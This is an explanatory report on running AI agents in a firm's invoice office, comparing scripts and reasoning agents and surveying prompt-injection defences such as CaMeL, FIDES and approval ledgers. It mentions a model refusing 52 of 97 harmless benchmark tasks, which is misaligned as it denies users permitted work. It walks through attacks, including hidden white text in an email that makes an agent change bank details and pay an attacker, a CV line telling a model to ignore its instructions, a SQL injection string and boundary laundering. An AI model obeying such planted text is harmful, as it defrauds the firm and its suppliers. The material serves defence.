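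These figures overstate the gain in consistency. Most of the original variation was in how the model worded its plan, while the tools it used and the results it reached hardly differed. The new system records the plan in a standard form instead of the model's wording, which accounts for much of the improvement. Dhage also allowed only one order of four steps, so this is closer to a test of a fixed workflow.

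Plans made in advance do badly when the right steps depend on what the agent finds. A plan written before the agent opens the supplier's email cannot provide for the three-year-old contract mentioned in it. In a small pilot for *VReAct* (2026), only 1 of the 12 runs that carried out a plan gave a correct answer, compared with 12 of the 15 runs that did not carry one out. *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026) found that an agent with a fixed plan almost never succeeded when it could not see the whole situation or undo its actions, though it gave up sooner and so wasted less. Token use is not the obstacle, since planning took up only about 3% of the tokens in *Plan Before Search* (2026), a study of search agents.

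### A script that a model writes once

A firm can also use a model to write a script, have an engineer review it and then run it unchanged. The firm pays for the model only once, so the saving grows with use. If writing the script takes *G* tokens and the model would otherwise use *r* tokens per transaction, the script uses fewer tokens in total after *G/r* transactions. Trooskens and colleagues measured *G* at 9,600 and *r* at 552 on a set of 400 simple requests, so the script breaks even after about 17 transactions. At 1,000 transactions, it had used one fifty-seventh as many tokens as the model. The script always gave the same output for the same input, while the model did so 95% of the time.

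The generated code was correct for 384 of the 400 requests, and tests caught the other 16 before release. The calculation leaves out the hours people spend specifying and reviewing the script. For a payment script, those hours would probably cost far more than the tokens.

Skipping the review is hard to justify. *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which six models wrote workflows for 29 real requests to an IBM product. When the models built each workflow in pieces, 74.1% to 97.8% of the workflows had a valid structure, at a cost of $0.008 to $0.20 each. When they wrote it in one go, 31.5% to 82.8% did. A valid workflow loads correctly and passes the right type of data to each block, but it can still perform the wrong action.

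A trial by Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, compared a script with a reasoning agent. Both collected breast-scan reports for 69 patients from a laboratory's web portal, in two rounds a week apart. The script decided correctly on 98.9% of the listed exams and the agent on 96.5%. The script took 16 seconds per patient and cost $0.03 per report, while the agent took 207 seconds and cost $0.19. The agent's results also varied more between rounds. But the agent used a small model from 2025, and the portal's layout stayed the same, so the trial did not test whether the agent would keep working after a layout change, which can break a script.

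### The invoice office redesigned

On this view, the office would divide its work according to whether someone can write the steps in advance and whether the firm can undo a mistake.

| Task | Who or what does it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read incoming invoices | Fixed workflow | Output must fit a schema |
| Pay invoices that match an order | Nightly script | Accounts on file only |
| Sort and price common disputes | Fixed workflow; code calculates the shortfall | Anything labelled "other" leaves the workflow |
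| Investigate unusual disputes | Reasoning agent | Reads the documents for one case and drafts a reply |
| Accept a claim or a new bank account | Clerk | Confirms a new account by phoning a number on file |
| Pay an accepted claim | Script | Pays only the amount the clerk recorded |

The reasoning agent still searches, compares and drafts, but it no longer has the tools to send email or release payments. If it misunderstands a contract, Weber gets a bad draft. Even this limited role may go further than the six agencies advise, because supplier contracts contain prices that the firm would not want to leak. The office can reduce that risk by giving the agent only the current case's documents, with bank details removed.

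The forged delivery note remains a problem, and a convincing summary from the agent may make Weber less careful when she checks it.

### The October 2025 outage

A script with enough authority can do more damage than most reasoning agents. On 19 October 2025, ordinary automation made DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend, unreachable in the company's Northern Virginia region. The automation maintained DNS records, which translate a service's name into network addresses. A program called the Planner wrote plans that assigned traffic to machines, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* sets out what went wrong:

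1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the plan in force, and then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied the latest.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, wrote its old plan over the new one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up routine deleted the old plan, and with it every address for the service.

No Enactor could then apply a new plan, so engineers had to repair the records by hand. They finished in under three hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. The system that manages servers for new virtual machines had overloaded itself while trying to recover, and the engineers had no established procedure for fixing this. AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

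The fault was a *race condition*, in which the outcome depends on the order in which two programs finish. A reviewer who reads only one program, or a tester who runs it alone, can easily miss it. The same inputs and state still produce the same action, but the state includes the other program's timing, which testers rarely control. The invoice office could have the same problem. If two copies of the nightly script start at once, both may find invoice 7734 unpaid and pay it.

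View two's ban on paying the same reference twice prevents this only if the payment service applies it at the moment of payment, rather than relying on an earlier check by the script. AWS is also adding a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer, which spreads traffic across machines, can remove after failed health checks. The outage is a poor argument for using a reasoning agent, because one managing the DNS records could have hit the same race condition and made mistakes of its own. It does show that a firm should set a script's limits according to the harm it could do, however predictable its code appears.

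### Work that is hard to script

The drawback of view four is that much useful work varies too much to script. AWS describes the ability to adapt to novel situations as the "fundamental value proposition of agents". *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2025), a case study on editing programs for industrial robots, found that a model handled all the corner cases without anyone listing them. A conventional tool would have needed code for each variant and for the ways variants combine, and ten yes-or-no differences between cases allow 1,024 combinations.

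A firm can recover part of this loss by letting a reasoning agent find a solution and then turning it into a script. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes such a system for network faults at Microsoft. The agent investigates a new fault and asks a person before changing anything. After at least ten successful runs, at least 90% of them with the same sequence of actions, the system can turn that sequence into a fixed workflow. After 50 more successful runs and a person's review of the logic, the workflow can become a script.

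Eight months after launch, scripts handled about 45% of runs, fixed workflows 30% and the agent 25%. The agent cost per fault had fallen by more than 70% while the number of faults doubled. One script failed when a firmware update changed the format of the data it read, and the system moved that job back to a workflow with a model until it was reliable again. These figures come from one company and have no comparison group. The thresholds are also fairly weak evidence of safety, since a system with a true failure rate of almost 6% could still complete 50 runs without a failure. The method relies on problems that recur, so it would help little with one-off disputes.

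The six agencies accept the remaining drawback because security practices, evaluation methods and standards for agents are still immature. Until these improve, the agencies want organisations to assume agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

Requiring a person to release payments may sacrifice little. Suppose a clerk who costs 40 euros an hour needs two minutes to check and release a payment that the agent has prepared. Letting the agent release it alone saves about 1.33 euros, so a single extra wrong payment of 400 euros cancels the savings from 300 cases. The agent still does the searching and drafting, which provide most of its value in such a case. Much more is lost in work such as repairing a network at night, where the action is urgent and waiting for a person prolongs the fault.

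## Can prompt injection be prevented or only contained?

Even the cautious invoice office in view four keeps a reasoning agent for unusual disputes, and a supplier can put instructions to that agent in any document it reads. Some developers try to prevent the model from following such instructions by training it or screening what it reads. Others assume that every model will follow some of them, and try to contain the harm. A firm can do both, but it has to decide which to rely on when the agent can move money.

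### Instructions and data in one text

Before the dispute agent acts, its harness joins the firm's instructions, Anna Weber's request and the supplier's email into one text. The model then predicts what should come next. The harness can put markers around the email to show where it starts and ends, but the markers are only more text. Training can teach the model to take them into account, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

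An attacker can type hostile instructions to the model (*direct* prompt injection) or put them somewhere the model will read while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page (*indirect* prompt injection). Only staff can type to the dispute agent, so the indirect form is the greater threat to the office. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example of it in the centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the applicant for interview.

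Scripts suffer from a different flaw with a similar name. Suppose the nightly script looks up each order by pasting the order number from the invoice into a query in SQL, the language of most business databases:

```
SELECT amount FROM orders WHERE number = '7734'
```

A supplier who enters `7734' OR '1'='1` as the order number changes the condition to one that is true of every order. The script then receives the amounts of all the firm's orders, and may find one that matches the invoice. Programmers can prevent this attack, called *SQL injection*, by writing the query with a placeholder and sending the value separately. The database fixes the query's structure before it receives the value, so it looks for an order whose number is the entire string and finds none.

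David C argues that this cure does not work for language models because they have no placeholder. A model only predicts the next token, and it handles every token the same way, whoever wrote it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be, and describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could repair his compiler by giving it a separate ticket for each file, but a model has nowhere to keep such tickets except in the text that an attacker can write. This judgement is about current models and does not prove that every possible model has the same weakness.

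The tools around a reasoning agent can also have ordinary flaws. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite a study that found 19 such flaws in 11 agent frameworks. An attacker could use these flaws to run their own code. Placeholders and similar fixes work in these tools as they do in the nightly script, so a firm has no reason to leave such flaws unfixed while it debates prompt injection.

### The case for prevention

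Developers train models to rank instructions by source, with the developer's rules first, then the user's request, and text from tools last. OpenAI automates part of this work with GPT-Red, which it trains to attack its other models. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red earns reward for successful attacks, while the defending models earn it for resisting and finishing their original task. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of unfamiliar scenarios against GPT-5.1, a model from 2025. One of its early techniques, a faked chain of reasoning, worked against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but works against GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. OpenAI found no loss of ability in the hardened model.

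Other defences screen or mark what the model reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that remove instructions from incoming text, prompts that repeat the user's task after the untrusted text, and *spotlighting*, which marks or encodes that text to make its origin more obvious to the model. David C accepts that such methods make attacks harder, but he is wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

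The strongest argument for prevention is that models' test results have improved quickly. Developers publish these results in *system cards*, which accompany new models. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, which compares models on an indirect injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The comparison used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The table adds figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat took from that model's February 2026 card.

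| Model | Setting | Success with one attempt | Success with more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan benchmark | – | 16.5% within 15 |
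| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Gray Swan benchmark | – | 20.0% within 15 |

Only figures from the same setting are comparable. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting and usually failed to in the other. The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, while the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker a great deal, though less than independence would imply. A firm can reduce the number of attempts by blocking a sender after the first suspicious tool call.

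Added safeguards lower the rates further. In tests of browsing agents, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes in 129 scenarios with them. One safeguard checks what the model reads for injected instructions, and another is a model reviewer like the one in view three. Zero successes in 129 independent trials would still be consistent with a true rate of about 2%.

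Later models have continued the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's October figures for its newer model as 99.99% resistance to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect. The lower figure is the relevant one for the dispute agent, which faces indirect injection. Cheaper models, which a firm might use to read invoices in bulk, are also improving, as Pogorelec (2026) reports of Claude Haiku 5.5 in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*.

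### Attackers who adapt

Most of these figures come from the companies that sell the models, and a model can become good at resisting the attacks it trained on. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but an attacker on the Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injection succeeded within 15 attempts 20% of the time. Training on more attacks can also make agents easier to hijack, according to research that Zorz (2026) describes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. Zorz warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

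In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that defences that scored well on fixed tests did much worse against attackers who adapted to them. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a more recent case that fits this finding. No attack succeeded in a commissioned test of Claude Code's auto mode, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each, but a researcher's targeted attack worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* to have found attacks that succeed against leading models from every provider, but it sells security for AI systems and so has an interest in the result.

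Cisco tested 15 models with attackers who could rephrase a request over several messages. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the attack success rate rose from 2.7% with a single message to 24.7% with several for GPT-5.4, and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate fell for three Amazon models. The attackers talked to the models directly, so the figures do not apply to hostile emails. But a supplier who receives replies from the dispute agent is in a similar position, because each reply shows what the last attempt achieved.

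### CaMeL: a plan, a reader and an interpreter

Supporters of containment design the system so that a deceived model can do little. View two's rules on tool arguments and its sandboxes already limit what an agent can do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, adds a record of where each piece of data came from. Their system, CaMeL, works in five steps:

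1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but none of the data. It writes a short program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, such as the amount in an email, the interpreter gives the text to a second, *quarantined* model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
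4. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, showing where it came from and who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their records.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against policies that the firm has written as short functions.

An instruction hidden in an email reaches only the quarantined model and cannot add a step to the plan, as with the early plans in view four. But *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that separation alone does not stop an attacker from corrupting the data in a correctly chosen tool call. If the plan pays whatever account the email names, the attacker can redirect the payment without changing the plan. The records and policies in steps 4 and 5 deal with that case.

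### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

Microsoft's system, FIDES, attaches two labels to each piece of data, one for trust and one for secrecy. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give exact rules for combining them. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. The secrecy label lists the people who may read the data, and for anything derived from two items *x* and *y*,

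readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose Weber and the finance manager are allowed to read a contract, and Weber and supplier 2081 are allowed to read an email. Only Weber may read both, so FIDES labels a draft based on them as readable only by her. It would refuse to send the draft to the supplier even if the text contained no prices, because the label depends on the draft's sources, not its content.

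One basic policy allows a consequential action only when trusted data led to it. Another allows a message only when every recipient may read everything that went into it. A firm can set these policies separately for each argument of an action, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting a message body that summarises an untrusted web page.

CaMeL plans the whole task at the start, while FIDES chooses one step at a time and can respond to trusted results. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. If the next step depends on the contents, a quarantined model can read them and answer a question in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among the four kinds of claim in view four's schema carries two. These answers are too small to contain an instruction,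 but a hostile email can still influence which one the model gives.

Both systems follow a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists spotlighting and a detector called Prompt Shields among the defences Microsoft uses besides FIDES.

### Meta's Rule of Two

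A firm can apply a simpler form of containment without tracking any data. Meta's "Rule of Two", which the company published in October 2025, names three properties of an agent:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these three properties within one session. If a task needs all three, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to supervise the agent.

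The original dispute agent has all three, because it reads suppliers' emails, sees contracts and releases payments. The version in view four has only two, because it cannot send email or release payments. The rule is easy to check from a list of tools, but it misses some risks. An agent that reads hostile email and can send messages, but cannot see private data, satisfies the rule and could still send fraudulent messages in the firm's name.

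David C recommends a stricter principle from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A supplier may submit a claim but not pay it, so an agent that has read a supplier's email may record the claim, but something else must release the money.

### What containment costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Shi and colleagues used for Progent. They also tested a plain agent, with and without the same policy checks. The table shows the share of tasks that each completed using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, when there was no attack.

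| Tasks | Plain agent, no checks | Plain agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the plain agent without policy checks, and none against either the plain agent or FIDES with the checks on. Without the checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, because the planning model could still open an untrusted variable and carry on. The security therefore came from enforcing the policies. Hiding data in variables let the agent do some of the work that the policies would otherwise have blocked.

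The policies should block many of the lost tasks. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in groups of agents on 112 tasks about industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because agents had to plan before seeing the data and could not add a step when a result made one necessary. In other failures, an agent requested records from one period, received records from a nearby period, and continued as if they were the right ones. A dispute agent could make the same mistake with two deliveries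 a day apart.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks with each model. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and not at all against GPT-5.5. On this benchmark, training gave the newest models most of the protection that CaMeL gave the older ones. They caution that GPT-5.5's zero may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than immunity to stronger ones. Prevention can also interfere with harmless work. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

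*CaMeLoT*, another successor to CaMeL, adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents normally look at the screen before every action, which conflicts with planning in advance, so the planner writes a plan with a branch for each expected situation. This approach kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, but it was still vulnerable to *branch steering*, in which an attacker cannot add a step but can deceive the agent into taking a harmful branch already in the plan.

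The tracking software can also have faults. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Garby and others found CaMeL's interpreter can label a value as trusted when an untrusted condition determined it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that several Python features make it hard to prove how information will flow through a plan.

### An email with false bank details

Suppose Weber asks the dispute agent to settle supplier 2081's claim on invoice 7734. An attacker who has broken into the supplier's mailbox sends an email claiming 400 euros and giving a new bank account. In white text, the attacker adds that the finance team has verified the account, and tells the agent to update the supplier's record and pay today.

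In this example, the agent has no defences and, unlike the earlier versions, has a tool for changing bank details. The attack might go as follows:

1. The harness adds the whole email, including the white text, to what the model reads.
2. The model accepts the hidden line as a fact about the firm and as an instruction.
3. It requests the change to the supplier's record, and the harness carries it out.
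4. It requests a payment of 400 euros. The account now matches the one on file, because the agent has just put it there.
5. The bank pays the attacker. The next night, the script pays the supplier's other invoices into the same account.

With tracked data, the planning model sees only Weber's request and writes a program such as this:

```
email   = latest_email(supplier = 2081)
claimed = extract(email, "amount claimed")
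owed    = value_received(7734) - amount_paid(7734)
account = account_on_file(2081)
if claimed == owed:
    release_payment(account, owed)
else:
    ask_clerk(7734)
```

The quarantined model reads the white text but has no tool for changing a record. No line of the program asks for an account number from the email, so the new account goes nowhere. The values in the payment come from the firm's own records:

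| Value | Where it came from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `claimed` | The email | Untrusted |
| `owed` | Warehouse and payment records | Trusted |
| `account` | The supplier register | Trusted |

The amount stated in the email still determines whether the program pays or refers the payment to a clerk. But at worst, the email can make the program pay the account on file a sum that the firm owes.

If Weber had asked the agent to pay "as the email says", the plan would have taken the account number from the email. The number would be labelled untrusted, and a policy that requires a trusted account would stop the payment. The policy would also stop the payment if the supplier really had changed banks, so a clerk would have to phone the supplier first.

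Tracking also helps with the forged delivery note, which passed the checks in the earlier views. If the warehouse keeps its own count of what arrived, `owed` comes to zero and the program asks a clerk. If the supplier's note is the only evidence, the amount has an untrusted label and the policy stops the payment. The policy also stops payment on every honest claim supported only by such a note, because the label cannot show whether the note is genuine. If a clerk accepts the forged note and records the 400 euros, the system will probably label the amount as trusted because a clerk entered it.

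### Hand-offs between scripts and models

Labels are useful only if every program passes them on, and a script can easily lose them. For example, when an invoice does not match its order, the nightly script might copy the supplier's remarks into a new case record without their label. The script never interprets the remarks, so a hostile instruction in them cannot affect it. But the dispute agent then finds the instruction in a record created by the firm's own software, and its harness may treat the whole record as trusted.

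Hostile text can also affect a script through a model. A hidden line in a PDF invoice can instruct the model in the fixed workflow to return a different bank account. The nightly script would then accept that account, just as it would accept one the model had misread. The model could also return an order number containing an SQL injection, which would turn the prompt injection into an attack on the script's database query.

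When one reasoning agent sends a request to another, the first agent's data can become the second's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering* and built an example with three agents, each running CaMeL. A coordinating agent had to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. It got the data from a database agent, which also returned a planted instruction. The coordinator put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data to an outside address.

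Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if agents call each other as tools and at least one tool returns untrusted data, some ordinary request will let that data shape another agent's plan. The proof assumes only that an agent can pass one tool's result to another. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The remaining attacks on the adapted AgentDojo all used boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped them all. On the equipment tasks, it lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

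An agent can also pass hostile text to itself through *memory poisoning*, in which false information enters the notes it keeps between tasks. The dispute agent might read an email in March, save a note that supplier 2081 has moved to a new bank, and use the note in June for an unrelated claim. Anthropic points out that the defences miss this because they checked and cleared the email months earlier, and the agent now seems to be reasoning from its own knowledge. An agent can also mislead itself without an attacker, by saving a mistaken guess and later treating it as settled. Attackers can also plant documents in a collection that the agent searches. In FIDES, stored data keeps its labels, so a note based on an email would remain untrusted in June.

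Tools hosted by other companies are another source of prompt injection. Anthropic warns that the operator of such a tool can change what the tool returns after a firm has approved it. A locally installed tool stays at a version the firm can inspect.

Each hand-off needs its own check:

| From | To | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Reasoning agent | The script stores the original author beside any text it copies, and the harness sets trust by that author |
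| Model in a fixed workflow | Script | The script checks type and range, uses placeholders in queries, and compares bank accounts with a record the model cannot edit |
| Reasoning agent | Reasoning agent | Instructions and data travel separately, and software refuses instructions built from tool results |
| Reasoning agent | Its own memory | Each note keeps its source and an expiry date, and no note can authorise a payment |
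| Outside tool | Reasoning agent | The harness labels every reply as untrusted, and the firm reviews the tool again after changes |

The first check requires changing a script that is not itself faulty. A firm that reviews only its language-model agents for prompt injection will miss the need for this change.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Tests can refute a claim of prevention more easily than they can support it. If *n* independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). Showing that fewer than one attack in 100,000 succeeds would take about 300,000 failed attempts, and the result would cover only the kinds of attack tested. The acceptable success rate depends on the stakes. If each attack has a 0.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 independent hostile emails succeeds is 63%.

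In a convincing test, independent attackers would study the defence, adapt to it and make thousands of attempts on an agent that reads email and releases payments. If the success rate stayed very low over several generations of models, the case for relying on prevention would be much stronger. A new kind of model that kept instructions and data apart internally, as a database does, would be even stronger evidence, and David C's argument would not apply to it.

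It is still unclear how much useful work an agent can do when it is contained. The FIDES tests used models that are now old, and Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any data policies, so neither study shows what a current model can do under the policies a firm would need. A better study would give the same current model the same tasks with no defence, with training and detectors, with tracking and policies, and with all of these together. It would report completed tasks and requests for human help as well as successful attacks. Anthropic told NIST that there is no agreed way yet to measure agents' security, which makes results from different companies hard to compare.

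On present evidence, prompt injection is becoming rarer but is still possible, so a firm should not rely on a model's resistance to it to protect payments. Better training still reduces how often the other controls have to stop an attack, and it may be enough by itself when the agent only drafts replies for a clerk to check.

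## Does human approval stop harmful actions?

Every view so far leaves some decisions to a person. That person can stop a harmful action only if they see the request in time, are still paying attention, and can tell what is wrong from reading it.

### When each agent needs approval

One approval of the nightly script covers every run until someone changes the code. The approver should be someone other than the engineer who wrote it. An author who misunderstood the matching rule will probably misread it again, and a dishonest author would approve their own theft. The approval should cover only one exact version. The firm can store a fingerprint of the approved program file and have the server refuse to run any other, so that every edit needs a new approval. Changes to settings and permissions should need one too, since Hardy's compiler became dangerous when it gained a new permission. A reasoning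 agent's harness is also ordinary code, and AWS counts code review among the practices that remain essential for such components.

The dispute agent's actions are unknown until the model proposes them, so approval has to come during the run.

With *approval of each action*, Weber sees an exact amount and recipient, but only one step at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action may not contain the information she needs. A copy and a later upload can each look routine but together leak a contract, as with the server inventory in Tether's example.

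*Approval of a plan* lets her see how the steps fit together. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably poor rather than dangerous, but the gap suggests that people read plans more closely. However, if the agent writes the plan before reading the documents, it can't include the amount, so she would approve "pay the shortfall" without knowing the most important detail.

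With *approval of high-impact actions*, a person reviews only the requests where a mistake would do serious damage or be hard to undo. AWS's examples are changing valuable production data, starting a financial transaction and sending sensitive information outside the firm. Someone has to list these actions, and any they leave out will run without approval.

Requiring approval from two people works like Saltzer and Schroeder's deposit box with two keys. For example, if each person independently catches half of the wrong payments, together they catch three quarters. But if the second person signs because the first has signed, they still catch only half, with twice the effort.

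An approver can also edit a proposed action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that sends a proposed action to a person, who can change its values before it runs. With this option, Weber could correct a payment from 430 euros to 400 instead of rejecting it.

In the invoice office, these forms might apply as follows:

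| Agent and action | What needs approval | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly script pays matching invoices | Each new version of the code, settings and permissions | A second engineer; the finance manager for the payment rules |
| Fixed workflow reads invoices | The same, plus any change of model or prompt | A second engineer |
| Dispute agent reads documents and drafts replies | Its tools and limits, in advance | The finance manager |
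| Dispute agent pays a simple shortfall | The exact payment | Weber |
| Dispute agent settles a complicated claim | The plan, then the exact payment | Weber |
| Any agent or clerk changes a supplier's bank account | The exact change | Two clerks, one of whom phones the supplier |

### What an approval must specify

Suppose Weber approves 400 euros to supplier 2081 for invoice 7734, and the harness adds "Weber approved the payment" to the model's prompt. The model may apply that sentence to a different payment, the harness may drop it when shortening the history, and a supplier can write the same sentence in an email. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, therefore argue that approvals should be kept in lasting records outside the prompt, where the agent cannot change them.

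Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, give an exact definition of such a record:

approval = (*σ*, *e*, *b*)

The action *σ* consists of the person whose authority the agent acts on, the operation, its complete arguments and the resource it affects. The confirmation *e* identifies the one occasion when Weber saw and approved that action. The budget *b* is the number of times the action may run, which is one for a payment. The stored record also contains a start time, an expiry time, and the agent, session and task that may use it.

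If the agent changes the bank account after Weber has agreed, *σ* changes too and the approval no longer covers the call. This guards against *approval laundering*, in which the action that runs differs from the one the person approved. The harness also has to take the values on Weber's screen from the same record, because if the model writes the summary she reads, she may agree to something the record does not contain.

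Software must recognise the same action in different forms. For example, it should treat payments of "400 EUR" and "400.00 euros" to the same account as identical, but distinguish payments to account numbers that differ by one digit. Xu and colleagues wrote rules for each tool to make this comparison. On 324 pairs of equivalent calls, the rules reduced the share of pairs that went unrecognised from 13.9% to 0.9%. They never treated calls with different effects as the same.

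An expiry time matters because facts change. Weber's approval at 14:05 may be wrong by 15:00 if the supplier has issued a credit note. She may also change her instructions. Shah and Kathrotia cite a method that tracks which permissions depend on each part of an instruction, so that the harness withdraws only the permissions that depend on the part she changed.

Human approval can't stop a harmful action that never triggers an approval request. When Xu and colleagues deliberately put read-only labels on tools that make changes, unsafe actions went ahead in 97.1% of 9,584 test cases. The people who label tools therefore need to be as careful as the people who approve actions.

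### One approval, several payments

Many systems already issue a single-use token for each approved action, but this does not prevent a double payment, because the same approval can be used to get a second token. Suppose the dispute agent pays the 400 euros, but a network fault stops the bank's reply from arriving. The agent treats the payment as failed and requests it again. Weber's approval is still valid, so the authorization server issues a new token and the bank pays another 400 euros.

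Xu and colleagues call this *semantic replay*. They ran agents based on three families of models on 282 high-risk actions and left the outcome uncertain in four ways, for 10,152 runs in all. The agents requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of them:

| What happened after the first request | Runs in which the agent repeated it |
|---|---|
| The reply was lost | 58.0% |
| The request timed out | 46.0% |
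| The result was ambiguous | 31.0% |
| Another agent took over, or the agent restarted | 24.0% |

These rates apply only after something has gone wrong, so they don't show how often double payments happen in ordinary use. But retrying after a timeout is sensible, and better training may not remove it.

The remedy is to count uses of the approval itself, in storage that survives crashes. In the system that Xu and colleagues built, the steps are:

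1. When Weber approves the payment, a ledger creates one record for that action and confirmation. Any later request based on the same approval gets the same record, with no extra uses.
2. Before the payment, the ledger marks the record as in use, in a single step that two programs cannot both complete.
3. The harness sends the payment with a key derived from the record.
4. When the payment service returns a receipt with that key, the ledger marks the approval as spent. If no receipt arrives, the harness tries again with the same key, and the payment service returns the earlier result instead of paying twice.

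The last step depends on a payment service that recognises repeated keys. If the service doesn't, the ledger still limits how many uses it admits, but a crash between payment and receipt can cause a second payment. Xu and colleagues tested the ledger with a service that does recognise them, killing and restarting the program at different points in 12,000 tests, and found no duplicates. In their comparison, Progent, which keeps no count of approvals, let through every repeat. The rule in view two against paying the same reference twice would also catch a repeated payment. Counting approvals is more general because it covers actions without a reference number, such as sending an email. It also suits a script that retries after a timeout.

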